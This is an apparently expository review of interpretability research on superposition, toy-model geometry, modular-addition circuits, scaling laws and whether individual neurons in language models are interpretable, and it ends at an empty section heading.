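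The change from dropping to sharing is abrupt. To isolate it, the team trained networks with two features and one dimension, and varied the second feature's importance, relative to the first, from 0.1 to 10. If we ignore *b*, we can calculate where the change occurs by adapting the previous section's comparison to values between 0 and 1 and a second feature with relative importance *I*. Dropping that feature gives an average loss of *Ip*/3, and storing the two in opposite directions gives (1 + *I*)*p*²/6. (The mean square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and that of the smaller of two such numbers is 1/6.) Sharing is therefore better than dropping the second feature when *p* < 2*I*/(1 + *I*). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when it occurs on fewer than about 18% of inputs.

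The original analysis compared only a few candidate arrangements. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the original paper, calculated the exact loss for networks without *b* and found another. When two unrelated features are both common and important, they can end up sharing one direction, at length 1/√2, so that the network outputs their average for both. If both are always present and equally important, the loss is 1/12, compared with 1/3 for either dropping one feature or giving the two opposite directions.

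When a network represented 400 equally rare and important features in 30 dimensions, their directions formed small geometric figures. Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature had by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of the squared projections of all the features' directions onto it. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. The trained features clustered at fractions such as 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/3 (triangles), 3/4 (tetrahedra) and 2/5 (pentagons). Different figures tended to occupy perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its figure.

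When some features are rarer than others, these figures distort, and a large enough difference produces a different arrangement. The team started from a pentagon whose features each occurred on 5% of inputs, then made one feature rarer. The other features' directions moved into its space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement became two pairs of opposite directions, with none for the rare feature. Features that are all rare are therefore easier to store together, but a feature much rarer than the others may not be stored.

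Features that occurred together got perpendicular directions if there was room and neighbouring ones if there was not. In one experiment, three pairs of features shared two dimensions, and the members of each pair always appeared together but with independent strengths. When the pairs were rare, the six directions formed a hexagon with partners side by side. When they were present on a quarter to a half of inputs, the network used a single direction for the sum of each pair. It discarded the difference between the two features even though, unlike in the French-and-cooking example of the previous section, the data was enough to separate them.

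Elhage and colleagues suspected that the geometric figures were partly specific to their model, and later work supports this. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analysed a network with squared rather than ReLU activations, in which, according to Shi and colleagues, the features that share tend to form one large block instead of small polygons. Sharing helps that network only if a feature's values are more heavy-tailed than a bell curve, meaning that the average fourth power is more than three times the square of the average square. For a feature that is 1 or −1 on a fraction *p* of inputs and zero on the rest, this ratio is 1/*p*, so the feature has to occur on fewer than a third of inputs. Prieto and colleagues found clusters and cycles in networks trained on correlated data. The general trade-off between dropping and sharing features seems robust, but the shapes seem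 to vary with the network and the data.

### Sharing without a shortage of room

In these experiments, features share neurons because the layer is too small. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes incidental polysemanticity, which has a different cause and can occur even when there is a neuron for every feature.

The demonstration uses a similar autoencoder, but with at least as many hidden units as features, only one feature present at a time, and a penalty on the total size of the activations. Initially, every unit has a small random connection to every feature. Training strengthens each connection in proportion to its current size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. Large connections grow and small ones vanish, until only one unit represents each feature. By chance, one unit can start with the strongest connection to two features, such as dogs and airplanes. If the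 two connections have the same sign, the features interfere and the weaker connection disappears. If the signs are opposite, dogs make the unit positive and airplanes make it negative. Each feature then produces a negative output for the other, which the final ReLU sets to zero, so the features don't interfere and training does not separate them.

In a layer of *m* units, two features have the same strongest unit with probability 1/*m*, and their signs are opposite half the time. Since *n* features form about *n*²/2 pairs, the expected number of units shared with opposite signs is roughly *n*²/(4*m*). For 256 features, that is 64 shared units in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments over this range agreed fairly well with the formula. To bring the expected number below one, the layer would need more than 16,000 units, or 64 for every feature.

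The effect probably depends on the training data, because sharing a unit does not raise the loss if the two features never occur together. If they did occur together, they would partly cancel, and training would tend to separate them. However, most pairs of unrelated features in real data very rarely occur together, and the paper found that noise in the neurons can also cause the effect. Features that share a unit in this way even meet the previous section's two conditions for superposition, although the network had enough dimensions.

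### Modular addition

In the next experiment the researchers knew the task but not the features. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Early in training it memorised the answers to those pairs as a table, which it later replaced with sums of waves.

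A smaller modulus shows how this works. Take 3 + 6 with remainders after division by 7, so the answer is 2. The network places each number on a circle, at an angle of *w* = 360°/7 per unit, and stores the cosine and sine of the angle. For 3 these are −0.90 and 0.43, and for 6 they are 0.62 and −0.78. It then combines them using the identity

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

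which gives (−0.90 × 0.62) − (0.43 × −0.78) = −0.22. The matching identity for the sine gives 0.97. These two numbers are the position of the sum on the circle. To score a candidate answer *c*, the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is correct. It repeats the calculation with waves that go around the circle several times as fast and adds the scores.

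| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave at 1 × *w* | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Wave at 2 × *w* | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

A single wave gives the neighbours of the right answer fairly high scores. Adding a second wave that peaks at the same answer but dips at its neighbours increases the right answer's lead over them from 0.38 to 1.60.

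The network that Nanda and colleagues trained used five waves, at 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic frequency. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. The neurons affected the answer almost entirely through ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Deleting those ten directions from the activations made the network perform worse than random guessing.

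This structure is distributed unevenly. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the neuron's variance, and for 44 of them that frequency is 14. "Follows frequency 14" is therefore an accurate label for a neuron, but it also applies to 43 others and leaves out addition. The ten directions are better because each has a definite meaning, though no everyday word describes any of them. The formula describes what the neurons do together, predicts the effects of interventions, and is much shorter than the table it replaced.

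The wave-based circuit also began to form thousands of rounds before a test of behaviour alone would have detected it. It developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 rounds of training, alongside the memorised answers, while performance on unseen sums stayed poor. Accuracy on those sums rose only afterwards, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

The general formula carries over to other networks better than the list of frequencies does, because addition alone doesn't determine which frequencies a network uses. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that the number of frequencies used by one-layer networks without attention is about half the modulus, which would be 56 here, and that changing the training settings can produce different circuits.

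### The compressed-computation dispute

The toy autoencoder only had to reproduce its inputs. It is harder to establish whether training also leads networks to compute more functions than they have neurons, and researchers have disagreed about a small network that seemed to do so. Braun and colleagues introduced this network in 2025. It has 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and is trained to apply a ReLU to each input using only 50 neurons. The obvious strategy is to compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the rest, which gives an average squared error of 0.083 per feature after dividing by the probability that a feature is nonzero. The trained network had a lower error, which looked like computation in superposition.

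In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The original network embedded its inputs in 1,000 dimensions along random, not quite perpendicular directions. A residual connection carried the inputs past the neurons to the output, so some of each input leaked into the other outputs. They showed that training this network is equivalent to training a plain network on the target ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where the matrix *M* mixes the inputs.

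When Shi and colleagues set *M* to zero, the advantage disappeared. A random *M* restored it, and within limits, more mixing gave a lower loss. When they continued training a network on clean targets after training it with mixing, its loss went straight back to that of the obvious strategy, so mixing had not simply helped it find a better solution. The neurons also concentrated on the 50 directions that *M* amplifies most. The explanation is incomplete, since weights built by hand from *M* beat the obvious strategy but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs. Even so, the original claim seems hard to reconcile with the result for *M* = 0.

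Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixing and changed the loss. Training normally penalises the square of each error, and with that loss their network also computed half the functions and ignored the others. They penalised the fourth power instead. One error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 have the same total squared error, but the single large error has 100 times the fourth-power loss. The network now computed all 100 functions about equally well, with a fourth-power loss about 26 times lower than that of the best strategy without sharing. Every exponent they tried above 2 led to similarly even errors.

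They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output weights approximately invert the input weights. When they placed one feature's activation values on another feature's neurons, the strongest output became that of the second feature in every pair they tried, so the choice of neurons, rather than their exact values, identifies the feature. A version of the network with only three adjustable numbers, plus the list of sets, came within 13% of the trained network's loss. Artificial sets that overlapped as little as possible worked just as well as the learned ones, so the set of neurons that would name a feature in this network is largely arbitrary.

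*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) treats the dispute as a question about which decoder a trained network relies on. A short calculation supports this view. The 100 outputs are weighted sums of 50 activations, with no ReLU after them, so they lie in a 50-dimensional subspace whatever the neurons compute, and the network must miss any part of the target outside it. Clean targets are almost equally large in every direction, so no subspace is much better than another. If each input is nonzero with probability *p*, the squared error can be at most a fraction 3*p*/8 lower than that of the obvious strategy, which is 0.75% at *p* = 0.02, the value in the fourth-power experiments. Sharing could therefore hardly have lowered the squared error here, no matter how well training went.

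Mixing makes the targets larger in some directions than in others. Along a direction that *M* multiplies by μ, the mean square of the target changes by a factor of about 1 + 2μ + 2μ². For μ = −0.3 this factor is 0.58, so the network can leave out such directions with relatively little added error and use its neurons for the others, as Bhagat and colleagues observed.

The two papers are therefore compatible, and Heimersheim is an author of both, as well as of the original paper. The loss and the output stage together determine whether sharing neurons helps. In a separate experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network trained under squared error learned to compute the absolute values of many sparse inputs with shared neurons, but its outputs passed through a ReLU that could remove interference. Language models train on neither of these losses, so the experiments show that training can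 produce computation in superposition, but not that it does so in a language model.

### Rare features and scaling laws

In most of the toy autoencoders, every feature was equally rare, whereas features of real text presumably range from very common to extremely rare. Neural scaling laws describe the regular decline in error as models grow, and two explanations of these laws differ on what happens to rare features.

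*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that knowledge comes in indivisible units, or quanta, such as facts or skills, and that a network has either learned a given quantum or not. It also assumes that networks learn the most frequently used quanta first, and that the *k*-th most common is needed with frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1). A network that has learned the first *n* quanta still makes errors on inputs that need the others, and the total frequency of those inputs falls as 1/*n*^α. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the avoidable error of a network with *N* parameters falls as 1/*N*^α.

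They tested this on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input specifies a subtask and contains 100 random bits. The network has to determine whether three of those bits sum to an odd number, and which three depends on the subtask. The most common subtask appeared on about a third of inputs and the rarest on about one in 17,000. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly from most to least common, while the average error fell smoothly.

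Language models fit this picture less neatly. In six models of the Pythia series, the average loss fell with size at an exponent of 0.083. Taken literally, this means that halving the avoidable error would take about 4,000 times as many quanta, nearly all of them rare. Michaud and colleagues also grouped predictions into candidate quanta and tentatively found that their frequencies roughly followed the expected power law. On most individual words, however, the loss fell at several model sizes instead of just one. They call such predictions polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on many genes. If they are right, even a single correct prediction often depends on several pieces of knowledge. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law for subtasks from more basic assumptions, but its model suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel,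 not one after another.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, returned to the toy autoencoder and gave its features different frequencies. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing weight decay. With strong decay, the network stored only the most common features, and its error was proportional to the total frequency of the missing ones, much as in the quantization model. For example, if the *i*-th feature's frequency is proportional to 1/*i*^1.2, the error should fall roughly as 1/*m*^0.2 with the width *m*, so doubling the width reduces the error by only about 13%.

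Pushing every direction towards length 1 instead made the network store all the features, and its errors came from interference. In a network of width *m*, squared overlaps between well-spread directions are about 1/*m*, so doubling the width halved the error. This held for a wide range of feature frequency distributions but not for very steep ones, where poorly separated rare features dominated the error.

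Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, treating each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and its row in the final output matrix as the direction. The rows overlapped as the strong-superposition account predicts. Shi and colleagues give the fitted exponent for width as 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. (The Pythia exponent is much smaller partly because it measures size in parameters.)

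Under the quantization model, a small network would lack rare skills entirely, whereas under strong superposition it would store rare features but read them with more interference. Liu and colleagues' measurements favour strong superposition for tokens. But they measured the output matrix, where superposition is especially likely because the matrix has, by design, a row for each of about 50,000 tokens and only a few thousand dimensions. They did not measure the intermediate layers, where a rare feature has no reserved row and the network could fail to learn it.

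### What the experimenter supplies

In the autoencoder experiments, the researchers chose the features before training, usually made them independent, and trained the network only to reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues called their choice of a uniform distribution arbitrary and considered it very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Such experiments can show that training produces superposition under given conditions, but not that a language model's features are of this kind, or how many there are. Researchers also name every feature in advance, so the experiments cannot show whether a network would learn a regularity that nobody had listed.

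The features also combine linearly by construction, and each has a single direction. Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions. A toy network given only single-direction features provides little evidence about how common these alternatives are.

Modular addition avoids part of the problem, since the network learned to use waves without anyone specifying them. But the analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with one task and one circuit, and it succeeded because addition has a convenient mathematical description. Such a description was harder to find for modular multiplication, which small transformers also learn. Earlier analyses found that the network seemed to need all frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that these analyses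 had used the wrong waves. Multiplying remainders can be turned into adding exponents. After division by 7, for example, every nonzero remainder is the remainder of some power of 3. 3² leaves 2 and 3⁴ leaves 4, so 2 × 4 leaves the same remainder as 3⁶, which is 1. When the waves are defined over the exponents, only a few frequencies matter and the neurons fall into clear groups. The same weights therefore looked spread out in one analysis and sparse in the other.

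## Single neurons in language models: how much they say on their own

Researchers have no known features to compare a language model's neurons with, so they collect the texts on which a neuron is most active, write a description, and test whether the description predicts the neuron's activations on other texts. For several years the results were poor enough that most of the field stopped using neurons as its basic units. Several essays and papers from October and November 2026 argue that the field gave up on neurons too early.

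### Why researchers moved away from neurons

In 2023 a team at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activations, wrote a short description, and then used only the description to predict activations on other passages. Nick Cammarata, who started the project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, recalls in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the team's most generous measure. The essay also cites Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer language model, in which a rater scored neurons on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about the neuron.

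Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list three observations behind the shift. First, neurons respond to many unrelated inputs, and the best description of a neuron can change with the dataset. Second, the way a model represents something seems to change from layer to layer. Third, some computations, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once.

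Descriptions of ordinary neurons still predict their activity poorly in some recent tests. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from the contexts that activate them most, then used each description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. A network built so that only a few neurons can be active at a time scored 0.866. This was 43% higher than an ordinary network with the same loss, which implies a score of about 0.61 for the ordinary network.

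### Two poles in one neuron

The networks in the 2023 studies computed each activation from one weighted sum. Most current language models use gated neurons, which compute two sums, *g* (the gate) and *u*, from two separate lists of incoming weights. The activation is SiLU(*g*) × *u*. The function SiLU(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and positive, and close to zero when *g* is very negative. For example:

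- If *g* = 4 and *u* = 3, the activation is about 11.8.
- If *g* = 4 and *u* = −3, it is about −11.8.
- If *g* = −4 and *u* = 3, it is only about −0.2.

A gated neuron can therefore be strongly active in two ways, called its positive and negative poles. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, worked out what each pole responds to. When the gate is open, the activation is roughly *g* × *u*, which is large and positive when *u* + *g* is large, and large and negative when *u* − *g* is very negative. The positive pole therefore responds to inputs along the sum of the neuron's two incoming weight vectors, and the negative pole to inputs along their difference. These two directions are nearly at right angles in practice, so the poles can respond to unrelated properties. A researcher who describes the neuron as one unit may find it polysemantic even if each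 pole has a single clear meaning.

Splitting neurons by sign removes this source of confusion, but the confusion cannot explain the low scores of 2023, because those networks had no gates. Splitting also changes what a label refers to, since the name of a structure would have to include the sign as well as the neuron, and "neuron 500 when positive" might be sufficient.

### Transluce's neuron circuits

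The first strong evidence in favour of neurons came from work that the research lab Transluce released in November 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that makes a verb agree with its subject. They gave the model pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how much more strongly it favoured "are" over "is".

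They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two openings by its approximate effect on the verb score per unit of activation. They then kept only the most important neurons and set all the others to their average activations. The circuit's faithfulness is

(score with only the circuit − score with every neuron averaged) / (full model's score − score with every neuron averaged).

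If the full model scores 5 and setting every neuron to its average activation reduces the score to 1, a circuit that scores 4.8 has a faithfulness of (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. A circuit of about 200 neurons had a faithfulness close to 1. Setting only those neurons to their averages lowered the score almost as much as doing so for every neuron. Circuits built from the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the learned dictionaries that researchers had largely adopted in place of neurons, were about equally small and faithful.

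Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used the outputs of the MLP layer, which are in the coordinates of the residual stream, instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from these outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from activations. This supports the narrow definition of a neuron, which excludes such outputs. A better method of estimating importance closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

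Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons carried the step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for arithmetic, where small sets of neurons implement rules of thumb such as detecting the range a number falls in.

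The model has 458,752 neurons, so 200 is a very small share, and the count may include the same neuron more than once because it treats each position in a sentence separately. But the model needs all 200 for the distinction between singular and plural, which a single on-off feature could represent, and agreement is among the most common regularities in English. These circuits show that a computation can be distributed over few enough neurons to list. They don't show whether each of those neurons has a short description, which is the subject of most of the 2026 dispute.

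### The car circuit and recursive generalization

The best-known example of superposition in a real network came from InceptionV1, an early image model. One layer had a car feature, which seemed to spread over dog neurons in the next layer. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues concluded that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now considers this a mistake because no later neuron uses the combination, and explains the connections as ordinary generalization and composition. This was the only such circuit the team published, and Cammarata knows of no others. The reinterpretation removes an influential example of superposition, but mathematics and toy networks also support the theory.

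Cammarata's stronger evidence is that neurons stay interpretable in smaller networks. InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After retraining it with later improvements to the architecture, but with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. Small ones had neurons for broad categories, such as cars, while large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

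The toy autoencoders, by contrast, combined unrelated features when they ran out of dimensions. But most of them were trained on independent features, which had no coarser concept in common, and the one trained on fairly common correlated pairs did merge each pair. Real features are often related, so merging similar ones may be a better way to save neurons than combining unrelated ones.

For language models, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which

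- roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots
- about 7% had two related jobs
- about 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

The essay attributes most of the remaining appearance of polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops offshoots during training and those develop their own. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It later also came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron could reasonably conclude that it responded to two unrelated things.

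A neuron's history explains why "iy" and "do it yourself" share it, but neither phrase describes everything the neuron responds to. People can also find a chain of associations between almost any two phrases, so the claim would be stronger if raters judged random mixtures of texts in the same way and found no such chains. Observing the intermediate stages during training, as Cammarata did, is better evidence than a connection proposed afterwards.

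The model, the tools and the definition of success all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the difference doesn't measure how much neurons improved. The OpenAI measure required a description to predict activations, whereas the audit estimates how many jobs a pole has. The 90% is also a share of poles, not neurons. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one on both poles, and even those neurons can have two jobs, one for each sign. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and treats the percentages as a rough guide.

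### How weak activations widen a label

How an observer labels a neuron depends on how weak an activation they are willing to count. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that responds most strongly to the Titanic. It responds more weakly to stories about other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. "The Titanic" is a good label for the strong activations but much too narrow for all of them. A label that covers all of them, such as "voyages and technology around 1900", doesn't identify what the neuron responds to most strongly.

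Some of the neuron's other apparent functions were artifacts of the tool Cammarata's team used, which analyzed only the preceding text. The neuron was often active because the next word was likely to be "boat", and taking that word into account made these cases look related.

Different ways of weighting activations can give the same neuron different labels. Suppose that, in some dataset, a neuron has an activation of 10 on 100 words about the Titanic and 1 on 10,000 words about other voyages. Other voyages then make up 99% of the words on which it is active, 91% of its total activation, half of its total squared activation, and none of its activations above 5.

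Cammarata thinks researchers should respect each neuron's natural range instead of applying one percentile to every neuron. Cammarata reports that about 97% of neurons in small samples were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted, and says that including weak activations tends to increase the number of related things a neuron responds to more than it makes the neuron illegible.

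Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this more systematically by comparing neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using only a few active entries from a large dictionary. In one test, a judge tried to tell apart the activating examples of different units. On the strongest activations, the judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features. When the examples came from the whole range of activations, the judge did noticeably worse with neurons, and a neuron's broader activations formed several coherent clusters.

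Weak activations may also carry distinct information. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons important for one concept are consistently polysemantic, but that different concepts tend to produce activations in different ranges, with little overlap. If so, the same neuron could need one label when its activation is 2 and another when it is 8, and discarding activations below 5 would remove a concept rather than noise.

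A single label can describe a neuron accurately but omit the different roles of its weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined a neuron that mostly responds to numbers, in a network trained to have very few nonzero weights. The neuron has nine nonzero incoming weights, each with its own interpretation. Some respond to single-digit numbers, others to two-digit or three-digit ones. "Detects digits" summarises what these weights do together, but would help little in predicting the effect of removing one.

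### Goodfire's tests of neurons as units

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested three claims about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: that most of the effect of neurons comes from strong activations, that each neuron has few roles, and that short descriptions can predict when it is active. This model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which the MLP layers consist of many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token.

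For the first claim, the team kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 expert-neuron activations in each layer for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

For the second claim, the team looked at what a neuron does rather than only at the texts that activate it. For each of a range of activations, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, and called this a subcircuit. They then grouped similar subcircuits into "modes". Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron's activation has similar causes and effects in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, and the rest had a few. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons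 are genuinely polysemantic.

One of their examples is a neuron that usually responds to "Colorado" but occasionally to "tornado". The two words end in the same letters, which may be why they share a neuron, much like "iy" and "diy". The tornado response is easy to miss. If it accounted for one strong activation in 200, a random sample of 100 strong activations would include no tornado examples about 61% of the time. The description "Colorado" would also be right for 99.5% of strong activations, so adding "and tornado" would hardly improve an average score. The tornado response could still matter a great deal in a text about tornadoes.

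For the third claim, research agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which the team tested in three main ways.

In the detection test, a judge model read the neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternatives were random text, a fairly easy comparison because random text rarely resembles what the description mentions. False alarms are also a problem when a neuron is rarely active. If the judge made 5% errors in both directions and the neuron were strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, only about 2% of the passages the judge selected would be correct.

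**Simulation.** The team removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted token by token from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that the method could have undone. The test is harder than detection because it depends on the size of the activations as well as their presence. It also measures an effect on the model's output. For strong activations, it is the best evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons contribute.

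**Synthesis.** Given a description of a neuron, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify what activates a neuron most strongly, but they may still be incomplete. A text full of references to Colorado could exceed the collection's maximum even if no one knew about the tornado mode.

The results support the view that strong neuron activations in this model are mostly readable. They are far from the 0.61 in *Sparse Transformer*, although that test used an ordinary network, a weaker model to write the descriptions, and examples from a wider range of activations.

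### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Like Tigges and colleagues, Shone and Dunlap looked at a neuron's effects as well as its inputs. A neuron's outgoing weights are fixed, so it may respond to unrelated texts while making the same contribution in each.

The main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It is active for questions about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and about the author of the fourth Gospel (John), and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. The neuron looks polysemantic if one considers only the topics of the questions, and an existing automated description of when it is active does not mention John.

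Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a readout of the words that an internal vector promotes, to examine a sample of such contributions. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This weakens the second objection, that each layer uses its own coordinates. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), applies neurons to safety tasks.

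The name "John" describes this neuron's effect well but is a poor guide to when it is active, because the neuron does not distinguish the password-cracking tool from the evangelist. Other parts of the model have to determine when "John" is the right answer. The 1% figure is therefore compatible with a much higher rate of polysemanticity on the input side, where earlier studies found it. Both sides matter for an intervention, because removing the neuron to change an answer about the Gospel could also change one about password cracking.

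Facts are the clearest case of readable but distributed structure. Shone and Dunlap found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a list of them explains the model's answer, even though no single neuron's label names the fact.

An MLP layer can store facts efficiently without readable neurons. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, built MLP layers that store facts without any training. Each fact links a key, such as France, to a value, such as Paris, and the layer stores it if its output matches the right value better than any other. The neurons' incoming weights are random, so each neuron responds to a random mixture of its inputs, and a formula determines the rest of the layer from the facts. The number of parameters grows with the number of facts *F*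 as *F* log *F*, which is the best possible rate. If the neurons behind facts in Llama are readable, that is therefore a result of how training shaped the model.

Removing neurons one at a time can also give a misleading picture of distributed structure. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examined neurons that help a model judge statements true or false. Some readable truth detectors normally contributed nothing or worked against the verdict, but they began to support it when the experimenters removed a core neuron, and their contribution grew with the extent of the removal. Removing only the dormant neurons would therefore have made them seem not to matter. Removing only the core neuron understates its effect, because the others partly make up for its loss.

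### Superposition in the residual stream

If neurons are mostly readable, superposition may simply be elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained language model has something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, and gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
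- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
- Correcting the errors would probably cost more than it saved.
- A method of parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

The second reason fits the architecture. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons, but the residual stream, which has to carry information between all the layers, has only 4,096 dimensions. The second reason also fits Liu and colleagues' measurement of strong overlap between tokens in the final output matrix. The fourth reason is weaker because it assumes that the decomposition found all the components, including those that matter on very few inputs.

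The fourth-power experiment in the previous section shows that training can make neurons compute more functions than there are neurons, but Linsefors's claim is about typical language models. The other reasons mainly concern the drawbacks of sharing neurons in this way. If those drawbacks are as large as she expects, sharing would help language models little. Her view is compatible with Cammarata's evidence, since a readable neuron can add its output along a direction that overlaps with many others. The neuron's label would then be reliable, but a measurement along its output direction would still pick up interference.

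### How many neurons a token needs

The Goodfire result for sparsity comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended it to 23 open models, 17 of them without experts. The study measured how many neurons each model must keep on a token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
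| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share of neurons that a model needs falls with size in all four families. In Gemma 3 it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, from roughly 37,000 to 1.3 million, so the number needed rises about 20-fold. The budget of 2.9% of the loss is somewhat stricter for large models because their loss is lower to begin with, which could account for part of that rise.

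The study also questions the original 7.8%. Goodfire removed neurons only from the experts that the router had selected and left alone a shared expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert too, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share it needed to keep to 12%.

Experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method grouped the tokens instead of the router, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from sorting the tokens. It is unclear how far this applies to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

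The study did not test any labels, so its results do not contradict the claim that individual neurons are readable. They do limit how useful readable neurons would be. At one label per second, a person would need more than three days to read the 286,000 labels behind a single token from the largest Gemma model. The small circuits that Arora and colleagues found avoid this problem because they explain one difference, such as "are" versus "is", rather than everything the model computes.

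### What average loss can detect

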